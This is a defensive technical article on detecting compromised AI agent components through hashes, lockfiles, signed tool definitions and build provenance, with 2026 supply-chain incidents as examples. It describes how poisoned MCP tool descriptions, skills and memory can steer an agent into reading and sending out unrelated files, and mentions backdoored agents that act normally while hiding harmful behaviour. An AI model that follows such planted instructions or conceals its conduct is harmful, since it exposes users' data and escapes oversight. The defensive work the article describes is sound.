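# Detecting compromised AI agent components with integrity checks, prompt provenance logs and monitoring

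## The parts of an AI agent and how they are compromised

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools. The model reads files, runs commands or queries a database, then uses the result to choose the next step. Few organisations write the whole program themselves. Most assemble it from software packages, tools, written instructions and models that other people publish and keep updating. These parts are the agent's components. In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker reaches victims through a component they already trust or choose to install. The attacker does not have to break into the victim's network, because the victim brings in the harmful version by installing or updating the component.

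Organisations have defended ordinary software against such attacks for years with file fingerprints, signatures and scanners for malicious code. Agents have the same problem, but it is broader because much of what steers them is plain prose. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that package signing, vulnerability databases and bills of materials (inventories of what a product contains) leave a gap because they don't cover components that load while the agent is running.

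### The components of one coding agent

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and divides each into a model and a harness, the program around the model that runs it in a loop, gives it tools and determines which actions need permission. In other agents, a general-purpose framework such as LangChain does part of the harness's work, but none of the eleven runs on one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is one of the eleven and is a convenient example.

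An agent's model runs on a provider's servers, and its harness runs on the developer's machine. Harnesses and tools depend on packages, which depend on other packages the developer may never have heard of. Even Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of about 100 lines, calls its model through a Python package, LiteLLM. Attackers published malicious releases of LiteLLM in 2026.

Agents get many outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting to programs called MCP servers. A tool definition consists of a name, a description and a schema for the tool's inputs (*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, 2026). A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Nine of the eleven harnesses support skills and eight support MCP. The model also reads a system prompt, which comes with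 the harness, and instruction files written by the user or team, which are named CLAUDE.md in Claude Code. Configuration files determine which servers start and which actions need approval. Memory consists of notes that the agent keeps for itself between sessions.

The table below combines the update paths in Anthropic's setup and plugin guides, its *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP* and its *How Claude remembers your project*.

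| Component | Who can change it | How a change reaches the user |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's provider | The provider changes what runs on its servers; nothing new arrives on the user's machine |
| Harness and system prompt | Anthropic | Native installations download updates in the background and use them at the next start |
| Packages | The maintainers of each package and of everything it depends on | A new installation or an update picks up newer releases |
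| Local MCP server | The server's publisher | The launch command fetches a package and runs it |
| Remote MCP server | The server's operator | The agent receives new tool definitions on connecting, or in mid-session |
| Skills and plugins | The author, and whoever controls the repository or marketplace | The user installs or copies them; some marketplaces then update them automatically |
| Project instructions and configuration | Anyone who can commit to the project's repository | The next download from version control brings them |
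| Memory | The agent | The agent loads its notes at the start of every session |

Several of these changes take effect without anyone reviewing them. A plugin for Claude Code bundles skills, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run at set moments). Anthropic warns that a plugin can execute arbitrary code with the user's privileges. Automatic updates are on by default for plugins from its official marketplaces and off by default for those from third-party marketplaces. A team can also keep its list of MCP servers in the project's repository, where one person's commit can add a server for everyone. In an interactive session, Claude Code prompts each user to approve such a server. In non-interactive runs and cloud sessions, which a person is least likely to be watching, it cannot show the prompt and loads the server without approval.

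Skills are hard to inventory. *SkillGate* (2026) lists package registries, Git repositories and manual copying as ways to install them, and adds that an MCP server can deliver a skill in its reply to a running agent, which need not leave a file on disk to inspect later. *@skills* (2026) found that 75 agents used 54 different project folders for installed skills. An organisation whose developers use several agents therefore has to search several places to find them all.

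Memory has no publisher, releases or signature. *SoK* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026), a survey of attacks on the agent supply chain, describes an attack that plants malicious records in an agent's memory through ordinary queries, with an average success rate of 76.8%. Removing a bad component may leave behind notes that the agent wrote to memory under its influence.

### Two routes of harm

A bad component does harm either through text that the model reads or through code that the model never sees.

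The clearest example of harmful text is a malicious tool definition. When an agent starts, it requests a list of tools from each connected MCP server and puts their descriptions in the model's context, the text the model works from. A malicious server can write instructions into a description, which the model receives before the user types anything. Models do not reliably distinguish information about a tool from instructions, so the model may follow the server's instructions. For example, it may open a file unrelated to the task and pass the contents to a tool as an argument. The agent has permission to do both, and no program on the user's machine has changed.

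Skills, instruction files and memory can carry harmful text in the same way. A protective sentence in an instruction file offers little defence, because Anthropic notes that Claude treats such files as context. Guaranteeing that an action is blocked requires a hook, which Anthropic says runs independently of the model's decisions.

Altered code can do harm without changing the model's behavior. A local MCP server runs as a process on the developer's machine and, unless it is confined, can read whatever the developer's account can read, including access keys. An altered server can answer every request correctly while copying data elsewhere, and the model receives only the correct answers. Yang and colleagues describe backdoored agents that perform tasks normally and show nothing unusual in their reasoning. The harmful code may also be in an indirect dependency, which can run before the agent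 first calls the tool because common package managers let packages run code during installation.

These routes leave different evidence. An altered tool description would appear in a complete log of the model's input, but a package that steals keys during installation would not. A malicious-code scanner might catch that package but would miss the description because it is ordinary English text. Since an MCP server has both descriptions and code, and a skill often has both instructions and scripts, clearing such a component requires checking both the text and the code.

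Text that an agent reads can also lead it to run code. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI travel agent that reads a blog while looking for hotels, then downloads and runs a Python library the blog recommends. They count the blog as part of the agent's supply chain. For detection, it makes more sense to treat the blog as input, because nobody approved it and there is no earlier version to compare it with. The library, however, is a component, and a check at installation could still block it.

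OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, included supply-chain vulnerabilities as entry ASI04 in its December 2025 Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), illustrates the entry with an exploit of the GitHub MCP server. The attacker planted text in a public issue and did not alter the server itself, so ASI04 covers more than tampering with components.

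### Approved once, changed later

A user approves a component once and then keeps relying on it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes this trust decision as "made once and consumed continuously". Between approval and use, a dependency may update itself, a movable version label may be moved to a different build, or a model's address may start to lead to another model.

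Users often approve a server by name without fixing its content. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user adds a server with npx, a program that fetches a package from the npm registry and runs it, and the command names the package but not the version. The release that runs then depends on what npx finds when it starts the server. Users have even less control over a remote server, because its operator can change it at any time. An MCP server can send a *list_changed* notification when its tools change, and Claude Code then refreshes them automatically. This is convenient for servers whose tools vary, but it also means that the model may read a different tool description from the one a person reviewed earlier.

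The harmful version can come from an attacker who has stolen a maintainer's password or taken control of the build system and now publishes under a name that users trust. It can also come from a publisher who intended harm from the start and released clean versions until enough people had installed them. Some components turn harmful without an update. Yang and colleagues describe tools with hidden logic that stays dormant until a particular context triggers it. Comparing versions does not detect these tools, because their code has not changed. Refusing every update would block security fixes along with malicious updates.

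Access controls do not reveal that a component has been compromised. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that after an attacker replaces one of an agent's dependencies, the agent still authenticates correctly and requests only permitted actions, and the audit log records all of this accurately. To determine whether a failure came from a poor decision by the model, a manipulated tool description or a bad dependency, investigators need records of the agent's components and inputs at the time.

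### Hashes, signatures, attestations and two kinds of provenance

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file or text, and it changes if any bit of the input changes. If today's hash matches the recorded one, the content is the same as it was when the hash was recorded, but it may already have been unsafe then.

Pinning fixes a component to one approved version or hash, so that the installer refuses or flags a different one. One way to pin dependencies is with a lockfile, which lists the exact version of each dependency and, for security use, its hash. Anthropic similarly pins each plugin in its community marketplace to a specific commit, which is one identified state of the source repository.

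A publisher makes a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that a holder of the secret key signed exactly this content. Malicious code can still carry a valid signature if an attacker steals the key or inserts the code before the publisher signs. For Claude Code releases, Anthropic publishes a list of the hashes of the program files for every platform. Since version 2.1.89, it has also signed the list, so one signature covers all the files. The list covers the harness but not the third-party servers or skills that a user adds.

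An attestation is a signed statement that software can check. In supply-chain security, it usually records how a software release was produced. Oswal and Cadeddu instead use the term for a signed record of the decisions to permit or refuse an agent's actions. A buyer who hears that a product "has attestation" should therefore ask what the attestation covers.

"Provenance" has the same ambiguity. Build provenance is a signed record of which source, workflow and build system produced a release. Prompt provenance is the origin of an instruction, and a prompt provenance log records each instruction that entered the model's context, its version and source, and the actions that followed. If a skill's author adds a harmful instruction and publishes it through the usual process, the build provenance will still be valid. A prompt provenance log would link the agent's later actions to that version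 of the skill, but it would not record how the skill's scripts were built. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that existing provenance frameworks do not cover models, prompt templates or tool descriptions.

### How to judge a detection method

The detection rate of a check is the share of malicious updates it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless updates it flags or blocks. A bare hash comparison has a very high detection rate because it flags every changed file. It also flags every harmless update, so as a test for malice it has a false-positive rate of 100% until somebody reviews the new version and approves its hash, and that review takes most of the effort.

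Time to detection is the interval between the arrival of a malicious version and the alert. A few minutes may be too long for code that runs during installation, since it can steal keys before the alert. A late alert still protects people who have not yet updated. Claude Code has a "stable" release channel that typically runs about a week behind the newest version. Anthropic offers it so that users can skip releases with major regressions, but the delay would also protect them from a compromise that others discovered within that week.

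The probability that an alert is correct depends on the base rate, which is the share of all updates that are malicious. Suppose an organisation's agents take in 10,000 updates a year, of which 10 are malicious. A check with a 90% detection rate catches 9 of them. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless updates. The security team therefore receives about 109 alerts, of which about 100 are false.

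A better detection rate hardly helps: catching all 10 adds a single true alert to the pile. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% removes 90 false ones, after which 9 of about 19 alerts are real. With detection rate *d*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of alerts that are real is

*d·b* / (*d·b* + *f*·(1 − *b*)).

When malicious updates are rare, *f* must be roughly as low as *b* for even half of the alerts to be real. If only one of the 10,000 updates were malicious, the check with the 1% rate would raise about 100 false alarms and at most one real one.

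The same arithmetic makes laboratory results look better than they are. If the 90%-and-1% check is run on a test set that is half malicious and half harmless, about 99% of its alerts will be correct, because the experimenter has chosen a base rate of 50%. The detection and false-positive rates can carry over from such a test if the test cases resemble real updates, but the share of correct alerts can't, because it depends on the base rate.

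Figures for the true base rate are scarce. *@skills* cites a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers in which 5.5% had tool-poisoning vulnerabilities. That percentage can't be used as *b*, because the study counted servers while the formula counts updates, and a vulnerable server has not necessarily been attacked.

A check that raises no alerts may not be working. While building their own control system, Oswal and Cadeddu found a verifier that had verified nothing for fifty days. Its status still read "ready" because the status depended on the absence of errors. An organisation can guard against this by periodically giving the check a deliberately altered component and seeing whether the alert arrives.

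## Comparing a component with a recorded hash

An organisation can detect changes to a component by recording its hash when it approves the component, then computing the hash again before each installation or use and comparing the two. Most of the tools below use SHA-256, a function that turns any input into 64 hexadecimal digits. Nobody has published a way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so in practice a match means that the files are identical.

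### A hash-checked installation

By default pip, the standard installer for Python packages, makes no check against tampering on the server's side. According to pip's *Secure installs*, users have to turn the check on with the option `--require-hashes`. It then works as follows:

1. A developer, or a tool that the developer runs, computes the hash of each package archive the project will use.
2. The developer stores the hashes in a requirements file, next to each package's name and exact version. The file normally sits in the project's repository, where colleagues and build servers get the same copy and the history shows who changed a line.
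3. At installation, pip downloads each archive, computes its hash and compares it with the stored one before unpacking anything.
4. If a hash differs, or if any package lacks one, pip stops with an error.

The last rule also covers dependencies of dependencies, because an attacker needs only one unhashed package to get code in. An approved archive can still run code during installation even if its hash matches. To prevent this, pip's developers recommend also using an option that refuses source distributions, which execute code when pip builds them.

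Some settings weaken the check without turning it off. Since version 26.2, pip has had a `--no-require-hashes` flag, which makes it verify any hashes it finds but accept packages without them. uv, a newer Python installer, does this by default, according to *hash.rs*, the uv source file that defines the setting. Another common mistake is to treat the output of `pip freeze` as a lockfile. The command records only package names and versions, according to the *Incident Report* from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry that pip downloads from. Without a recorded hash, pip has nothing to compare if different content arrives under the same version number.

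npm, the package manager for JavaScript, writes its lockfile itself. The npm's *package-lock.json* documentation describes an "integrity" field, which holds a hash of each archive, and developers commit the file to their repository. Two commands treat it differently. `npm install` can update the lockfile, while `npm ci`, which npm intends for build servers, stops with an error if the lockfile disagrees with the project's list of dependencies and never rewrites either file. The difference matters when a coding agent does the installing. An agent that adds a package with `npm install` downloads it and records its hash in one step, so every later check compares the package with a hash that no person chose.

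Lockfiles don't cover many MCP servers, because users often start them with npx, which npm classes among the one-off commands that involve no project file. Naming a version in the launch command fixes the server's own package, but npm can still pick newer releases of its dependencies. Publishers could once ship a locked list of dependencies inside the package, but npm has ignored such lists since version 12 and tells publishers to bundle the dependencies instead. A more dependable arrangement is to install the server in its own project with `npm ci` and have the agent launch that copy.

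Even then, the comparison covers only the archive at the moment of installation. Neither pip nor npm rehashes the installed files when a program starts. npm uses a package folder's modification time to judge whether its record of installed packages is current, but according to its documentation, someone can edit a file inside the folder without changing that time. Malicious code already running on a machine can therefore alter an installed package, and no lockfile check will follow until the next clean installation.

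### Where the reference hash comes from

Every hash check needs a first hash, which users usually get by accepting whatever the registry is serving at the time. Security engineers call this trust on first use. If a user runs pip with `--require-hashes` and an incomplete requirements file, pip shows the hashes of the packages it fetched, and its developers recommend this as a convenient way to start the list. If the first copy was malicious, later checks will accept it and reject any copy that differs from it.

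A recorded hash gives even less protection when it comes from the same source as the file. PyPI puts a hash in each download link, and pip uses it to catch corrupted downloads. But anyone who can replace the file on the server can also replace the hash in the link. pip's documentation calls this hash "not a useful guard against tampering", and it does not satisfy `--require-hashes`.

The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 shows that a malicious package can match its own manifest. StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for software build systems, analysed the two malicious releases. A Python package in the common "wheel" format contains a manifest called RECORD, which lists its files with their hashes. Release 1.82.8 contained an extra file of 34,628 bytes that Python executes every time it starts. RECORD listed this file with a valid SHA-256 hash, because whoever builds a package also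 generates its manifest, and the attackers had produced this release. The installed file would therefore have matched RECORD. In release 1.82.7, the attackers had put the same credential-stealing code inside an existing module, so checking the file names against an expected list would not have revealed it.

PyPI's own hash would also have matched, because it was computed from the file the attackers uploaded. A lockfile from the week before would have helped by keeping the installer on an older release, but no hash comparison would have failed. A developer who refreshed the lockfile during the attack would have recorded the malicious release's hash as the approved one. StepSecurity found that several widely used projects accepted any LiteLLM version above a minimum. Their users could receive the malicious release without having asked for LiteLLM.

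A lockfile detects tampering only if somebody changes the content behind a version it already lists. It detects nothing if attackers publish under a new version number, as these did. In that case, the lockfile only delays the update until somebody decides to install it, so the protection depends on whether that decision is sound.

### Pinning a tool definition

A client could also pin the tool definitions it gets from an MCP server, but the protocol does not help with this. In the current specification, dated 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives a definition seven fields (name, title, description, icons, input schema, output schema and annotations), none of which is a version or a hash. The project's list of changes in that revision includes a predictable order for tools and rules for caching them, but no way to identify a tool's version. SEP-1766, a proposal for servers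 to publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool, was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design note for software that intercepts MCP traffic. The July revision did not include it.

Adopting the proposal would make honest changes easier to track. It would do no more against a dishonest operator than LiteLLM's manifest did, because the operator would publish the new hash along with the new description. To detect such a change, the client has to compute the hash itself and keep its own copy. mcpseal, a small program, does this. It hashes each tool's name, description and input schema, writes the results to a lockfile that the team commits to its repository, and starts the servers through a proxy that blocks any tool whose definition has changed.

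The client also has to repeat the comparison whenever it receives a list of tools, before the descriptions reach the model. It can't rely on notifications, because the specification only says that a server "should" announce changes, and only to clients that have subscribed, so a malicious operator can stay silent. Hashing each tool separately works better than hashing the whole list, because the specification allows a server to offer different tools to users with different permissions. A hash of the whole list would then raise an alarm for one user and not for another.

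Take a made-up tool that looks up invoices:

```json
{
  "name": "find_invoice",
  "description": "Look up an invoice by its number.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "number": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["number"]
  }
}
```

JSON attaches no meaning to the order of the fields or to the spaces between them. A server may send `description` before `name` tomorrow merely because its programming library changed. To the model and the user the definition is the same, but its bytes differ, and so does the hash. To avoid this false alarm, the client first rewrites the definition in a canonical form, meaning one fixed way of writing any given content. RFC 8785, a published scheme for JSON, removes the optional spaces, sorts the field names and fixes how numbers and special characters appear. The result for this tool is a single line:

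```json
{"description":"Look up an invoice by its number.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"number":{"type":"string"}},"required":["number"],"type":"object"},"name":"find_invoice"}
```

The client hashes this line and stores the result. The software library assay-core works this way. An individual proposal posted to the IETF, the internet standards body, uses RFC 8785 for signed tool definitions.

Suppose the operator adds the sentence "Use this tool before any other" to the description. This changes the canonical line and therefore its hash, so the client can hold the tool back. The hash does not show what changed, so to get a useful answer from the user, the client should also keep the approved text and show the two versions side by side.

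The operator could also leave the description unchanged and add a required input called `context` to the schema. The model would probably fill it with material from the conversation, which the server would then receive. A client that hashes only the description would not detect this change. The table compares three ways of hashing the example.

| What changes | Hash of the text as received | Hash of the description only | Hash of the whole definition in canonical form |
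|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the fields | False alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| One sentence added to the description | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| New required input in the schema | Alarm | Missed | Alarm |
| New code on the server, same definition | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Canonical form still allows some false alarms. RFC 8785 keeps the order of items in a list, so a server that sends the required inputs as "number, year" one day and "year, number" the next will produce two different hashes for the same rule.

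Published recipes disagree about which fields to hash. ArkForge's *MCP Tool Description Drift*, a vendor's blog post, hashes the name and description, so it misses changes to the schema. The library ai-tool-guard hashes the name and schema instead, and so misses changes to the description, which is the more obvious place for a malicious instruction. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a developer who publishes as jkelly-dev1 tested real MCP servers and found that pinning what the approval dialog had shown the user caught one of eight changes. This is a personal project with few cases, so the fraction means little, but the result illustrates that a dialog may leave out text that the model receives.

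The safest choice is to hash every field in a tool's definition. Annotations, for example, describe the tool's behaviour, and if a client uses them to decide which calls need confirmation, a changed annotation could cause the client to skip confirmation. Even a complete hash can't detect a replaced icon, because the definition contains only the picture's web address, and the operator can replace the picture without changing the address.

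The bottom row of the table shows the most serious gap. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) built updates that kept a tool's name, description and schema but put unauthorised operations in its code. Pinning the definition cannot detect such a change. For a local server, the remedy is to hash the code and its dependencies too. Kan and colleagues argue that an approval should apply to the exact code somebody examined and lapse when that code changes. A client cannot hash a remote server's code because it never receives it.

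### ETDI's signed and versioned definitions

A pinned hash alone can't distinguish a change made by the tool's publisher from one made by an intruder on the publisher's server. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, that would tell them apart. It addresses what its designers call rug pulls, in which a provider alters a tool after the user has approved it, and tools that impersonate someone else's.

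Under ETDI a provider creates a pair of keys and gives clients the public one, for instance through a trusted registry or with the client software. Each tool definition then carries a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs, and the provider signs the whole of it. Any change requires a new version and a new signature. When the client receives a definition, it checks the signature, then looks up what the user approved earlier:

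| What the client receives | What it does |
|---|---|
| A definition with an invalid signature | Rejects the tool |
| A correctly signed tool that the user has never approved | Asks the user to approve it |
| The approved version with the approved hash | Continues without asking |
| The approved version number with different content | Logs tampering and asks again |
| A higher version number | Asks the user to approve the new version |
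| A lower version number | Logs a warning and leaves the decision to local policy |

After each approval, the client stores the version, hash and permissions for the next comparison. An intruder who takes over the server but lacks the signing key cannot pass off a new description as the provider's. With a pin alone, the user would have to guess who made the change. A malicious provider, or an attacker with a stolen key, can still sign anything.

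The published pseudo-code does not handle lower version numbers carefully enough. Unless the implementer adds a rule, the code logs the warning, stores the older version as approved and reports success. An intruder could then restore an old, genuinely signed definition that the provider had withdrawn because it requested too many permissions. An implementation should refuse older versions unless an administrator has explicitly allowed a rollback.

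A tool's code can change while its definition stays the same. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, a tool called "Daily Wallpaper" fetches pictures for some weeks, until its provider changes the code so that it also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads them. The version number stays at 1.0. ETDI includes in the signed definition a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests that a service accepts and the replies it gives. Checking this hash reveals a new kind of request or a new field in a reply. But if the altered wallpaper tool accepts the same request and returns the same picture, the hash still matches. Bhatt and colleagues also propose a policy engine that would judge each access to a file or service. It could stop the search, provided that the tool's accesses pass through it.

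ETDI also relies on the user to answer a prompt for each new tool and each new version, and honest providers release new versions often. If the organisation from the previous section, which has 10,000 updates a year, asked a person to approve each one, it would generate about 40 prompts per working day, and one in a thousand would concern a malicious update. Somebody who approved everything unread would be right 99.9% of the time, and a busy developer would probably start doing that. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the design has to balance security against usability. They built a demonstration but did not measure how many malicious changes users would refuse.

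A team can have one reviewer examine each change and share the decision through a committed lockfile, so that forty developers aren't each prompted about the same change. The reviewer still has to judge the content. Checking how similar two versions are, instead of whether they are identical, raises fewer alarms but lets small malicious changes through.

### Skills, prompts and a lockfile for agent definitions

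A skill is usually a folder, so its recorded hash has to cover every file's name and contents. Hashing only the main instruction file would miss a publisher's change to a script that the instructions tell the agent to run. For skills that come from a repository, a Git commit hash is convenient because it covers the whole folder. Neither a folder hash nor a commit hash covers a web page that the skill tells the agent to read while it works.

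System prompts pose a different problem. Many harnesses assemble them for each session and insert the date, the project name or the agent's notes, so the finished prompt has a different hash each time. It makes more sense to hash the fixed template and treat the inserted text as input.

Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, describes a full system of this kind. Its reference implementation, Rel(AI)Build, manages agent definitions, which combine a system prompt with a list of permitted tools, and also skills and other instruction files. They live in a central registry with a SHA-256 hash for each. When a developer installs one, the software goes through these steps:

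1. It fetches the definition, computes the hash again and aborts if the result differs from the recorded one.
2. It searches the text for passwords and access keys, using 13 patterns, and aborts if it finds any.
3. It enters the definition, its origin and the coding tools that will use it in a lockfile for the project, and adds the installation to an audit log.
4. It translates the definition into the format of each coding tool, for example Claude Code or Cursor.

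Before the translation, the software makes line endings in the prose uniform, removes spaces at the ends of lines and collapses repeated blank lines. This gives prose some of the uniformity that canonical form gives JSON. Two differently worded sentences with the same meaning will still have different hashes, which is desirable for an instruction file because the exact wording can affect what the model does. Madatha also scores changes by the share of words that two versions have in common. Ten new words in a prompt of 100 distinct words still count as low risk on that scale, but an exact hash detects even one.

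The lockfile also needs protection, because anyone who can rewrite the recorded hashes can make a tampered definition match. Rel(AI)Build therefore protects the lockfile with an HMAC, a hash computed from the content and a secret key. Someone who edits the lockfile without the key cannot produce a valid HMAC, and the software warns of the mismatch the next time it reads the file.

By default, however, the software derives the key from the lockfile's location on the machine. Madatha states that any process running under the same user account can obtain the key and forge a valid stamp, and describes the default as a safeguard against accidental damage, such as a badly merged edit. This is a large exception for the attacks considered here, because a malicious package or a local MCP server normally runs under the developer's own account, as do the commands of a coding agent that has followed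 a planted instruction. Any of them could change a recorded hash and compute a new stamp.

The stamp covers the hash of the central definition, but the agent reads the translated copy, so the stamp remains valid even if someone edits that copy after installation. The registry's recorded hashes are also only as trustworthy as the people who can change the registry. The check at installation stops someone who alters a definition without updating its hash, but a malicious change that gets through review will arrive with a correct hash.

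Madatha tested the installation check by altering ten definitions after their hashes had been recorded, and the check rejected all ten. Madatha acknowledges that this only confirms that "a hash check detects a changed hash". The test did not include legitimate updates, so it did not measure how often the check would interrupt ordinary work. Reviewing updates may take less work for instruction files than for packages. In Madatha's sample of public repositories, the median agent configuration file had 0.4 changes per month, few enough for a reviewer to read in full.

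Madatha suggests an organisational signing key as a remedy for the forged stamp, but the reference implementation does not yet support one. A digital signature would work better here than an HMAC because the developer's machine would hold only the public key, which can check a stamp but not create one. The private key would stay on a server that neither the developer's programs nor the agent can use. Malicious code on the developer's machine could still tamper with the checking program, so the comparison should also run somewhere the malicious code cannot reach, such as a build server that fetches the lockfile and the agent's instruction files and hashes them again.

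## Checking where and how a component was built

In March 2026, attackers with a maintainer's publishing credentials uploaded two malicious LiteLLM releases straight to PyPI, while the source code on GitHub stayed clean, according to Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026). Neither a hash comparison nor a review of the repository alone would have exposed them. However, Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* points out that the project's own build system had not produced the releases. Build provenance gives users a way to notice that.

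### From workflow to attestation

Many projects no longer build releases on a maintainer's laptop. They keep a workflow, which is a file of build steps, in the source repository, and a hosted service such as GitHub Actions runs it. With trusted publishing, a registry accepts releases from such a workflow without a stored password. npm has offered this since July 2025. With GitHub Actions it works as follows:

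1. The maintainer registers the repository and the workflow's filename with npm in advance.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues it an identity token, a short-lived signed statement of which repository, workflow and branch the run belongs to.
3. npm compares the token with the registered values and, if they agree, grants a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
4. Sigstore, a public signing service, also checks the workflow's identity and issues a short-lived certificate containing details of the build.
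5. The workflow signs the attestation under that certificate, and Sigstore enters it in a public log designed to make later changes evident.
6. npm publishes the attestation next to the package.

The maintainer has no long-lived signing key for an attacker to steal. The attestation contains the package's hash. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, its other main contents are the repository and commit, the workflow, how the build ran, and the date of the log entry. The log keeps this record even if the registry later deletes the package.

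Many packages have no attestation for harmless reasons. npm generates one automatically only for public packages published from a public repository through GitHub Actions or GitLab. Releases published through CircleCI have none, and maintainers can switch the feature off. The sample output in npm's *Generating provenance statements* shows verified attestations for 74 of a project's 1,267 packages, about 6%. A rule that refused packages without attestations would block the other 94%, though this is a single example from a manual and may not be typical.

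A package that stops having attestations is more suspicious than one that never had them. GitHub considers it a valuable signal when a new release stops using trusted publishing, because an attacker may have published it with stolen credentials. But a project that had simply moved to CircleCI would produce the same signal. For LiteLLM, the signal would have helped only if earlier releases had attestations and someone was comparing releases.

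### Requiring the expected attestation

A valid signature on an attestation shows that some build produced the package. An attacker can get a valid signature by building malware in their own repository, so users also have to compare the attestation's contents with what they expect for that package. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a widely used framework for build security, recommends comparing at least the builder, the source repository, the type of build and the parameters used to start it. The table applies this to a made-up MCP server.

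| Field | Expected value | Suspicious reason for a difference | Harmless reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | GitHub's hosted machines | The attacker built the release elsewhere | The project changed its build service |
| Repository | `acme/invoice-server` | The release comes from an attacker's copy | The project moved or changed its name |
| Workflow | `release.yml` | The attacker added a second workflow | A maintainer renamed the file |
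| Branch or tag | The tag `v2.4.0` | The release comes from an unreviewed branch | The release fixes an older version from its own branch |

Verification tools differ in whether they require the expected repository and release tag. The Janssen Project, which makes identity software, gives its users a command that includes both, so a valid attestation from a different repository or release fails. The command `npm audit signatures` reports how many packages have valid attestations, but that count doesn't show whether each package came from the expected repository.

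An attack on Red Hat's npm packages on 1 June 2026 shows why the branch matters. Somebody using a maintainer's account published more than 30 packages containing a worm that steals credentials. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) found that the packages had valid attestations from the right repository. The attacker had pushed a counterfeit workflow, under the filename registered with npm, to temporary branches. The nine branches that BoostSecurity recovered existed for 1 to 73 seconds. The attacker could avoid the protected main branch, where changes need review, because neither npm nor PyPI lets a maintainer specify a branch when registering a workflow. The attestation for one malicious release gives its branch as `oidc-61fff775`, but nothing in the publishing process checked the branch.

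The Red Hat attacker used a compromised developer account to publish a malicious package despite trusted publishing, which Mozilla.ai argues prevents such attacks. As optional safeguards, maintainers can require publication to go through a GitHub "environment" that admits only protected branches, and users can reject attestations from unexpected branches. BoostSecurity inferred from the attack's success that Red Hat had not required an environment, but it had not confirmed how the attacker got into the account.

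The instructions for these comparisons in an earlier version of the SLSA specification assume that an attacker can start builds and publish packages but cannot write to the source repository. That assumption fails if the attacker has stolen a maintainer's account.

### The 2026 flaw in trusted publishing

A stranger can take over the repository name that a check expects. GitHub gives each repository a number that stays the same when the repository is renamed, but npm checked only the name until a package's first release from a registered repository. If the maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository before that release, a stranger could create a new one under the old name, add a workflow with the right filename and publish a new version of the package. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Bloom Security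 found more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million downloads a month in total.

Bloom tested the attack on its own package. The resulting attestation was valid and contained the repository name registered with npm, so a user who compared names would probably have accepted it. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) notes that the attack required a repository that had never published the package, so users had no earlier attestation from it to compare.

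Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October. A new registration now expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes from it, and the first release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub did not say in its statement to Zorz whether this also applied to repositories that had published before the change. Bloom does not know whether anyone exploited the flaw. As a related safeguard, PyPI checks the permanent number of the repository's owner, according to its *Internals and Technical Details*.

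### Build Levels 2 and 3

SLSA grades builds by how hard their provenance is to forge. Level 1 requires only that provenance exists. At Level 2, SLSA's *Build* requires a hosted service to generate and sign the provenance, which exposes any change to the package after the build. To address tampering during the build, Level 3 requires the service to prevent builds from influencing one another, even within one project, and to keep its signing secrets away from the build steps.

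A build runs commands that the project chooses, along with any code those commands download. At SLSA Level 2, any developer who can influence these steps can compromise the build, so users have to trust all of those developers. At Level 3, users trust the build service instead. npm's built-in provenance meets Level 2. To reach Level 3 on GitHub, a project has to call a shared workflow instead of writing its own, which, according to SLSA, transfers trust to whoever controls the shared workflow.

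Isolation matters because builds often share a cache of downloaded packages. Suppose a project tests code from strangers in one workflow and builds releases in another. If both use the same cache, a stranger's code can leave an altered package there, and the next release build will pick it up. The altered package then runs inside the genuine release build, where it may be able to read the identity token from memory and publish with it. The repository's release code is unchanged, and every field of the attestation is correct. Level 3 forbids both the shared, writable cache and the access to signing secrets. In June 2026, GitHub restricted less trusted workflows' ability to alter the shared cache.

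A SLSA level applies to a single build, so an MCP server built at Level 3 can depend on packages with no provenance. This is deliberate, because otherwise no project could reach a level until all its suppliers had. Even at Level 3, the provenance need not list every dependency used in the build, so users may have to get a complete list elsewhere.

### The Source Track

Version 1.2 of SLSA added a Source Track, which grades how a project controls changes to its source code, something the build levels do not assess. According to SLSA's *Source*, Level 1 requires version control, and Level 2 requires a preserved history with signed records of who changed what and when. At Level 3 the hosting platform enforces the project's rules on chosen branches, and at Level 4 two trusted people must agree to every change on a protected branch. A project may exempt trusted bots, such as those that update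 dependencies.

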